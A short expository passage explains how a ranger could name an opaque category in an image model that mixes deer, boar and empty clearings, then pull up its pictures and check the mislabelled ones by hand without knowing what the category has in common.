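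A word can be useful even for a concept that nobody understands. If the ranger's model has a type that looks like a random mixture of deer, boar and empty clearings, the ranger could name it, pull up every picture the model assigns to it, and count how many are labelled wrongly. If the count is high, the ranger can check them all by hand without learning what they have in common.
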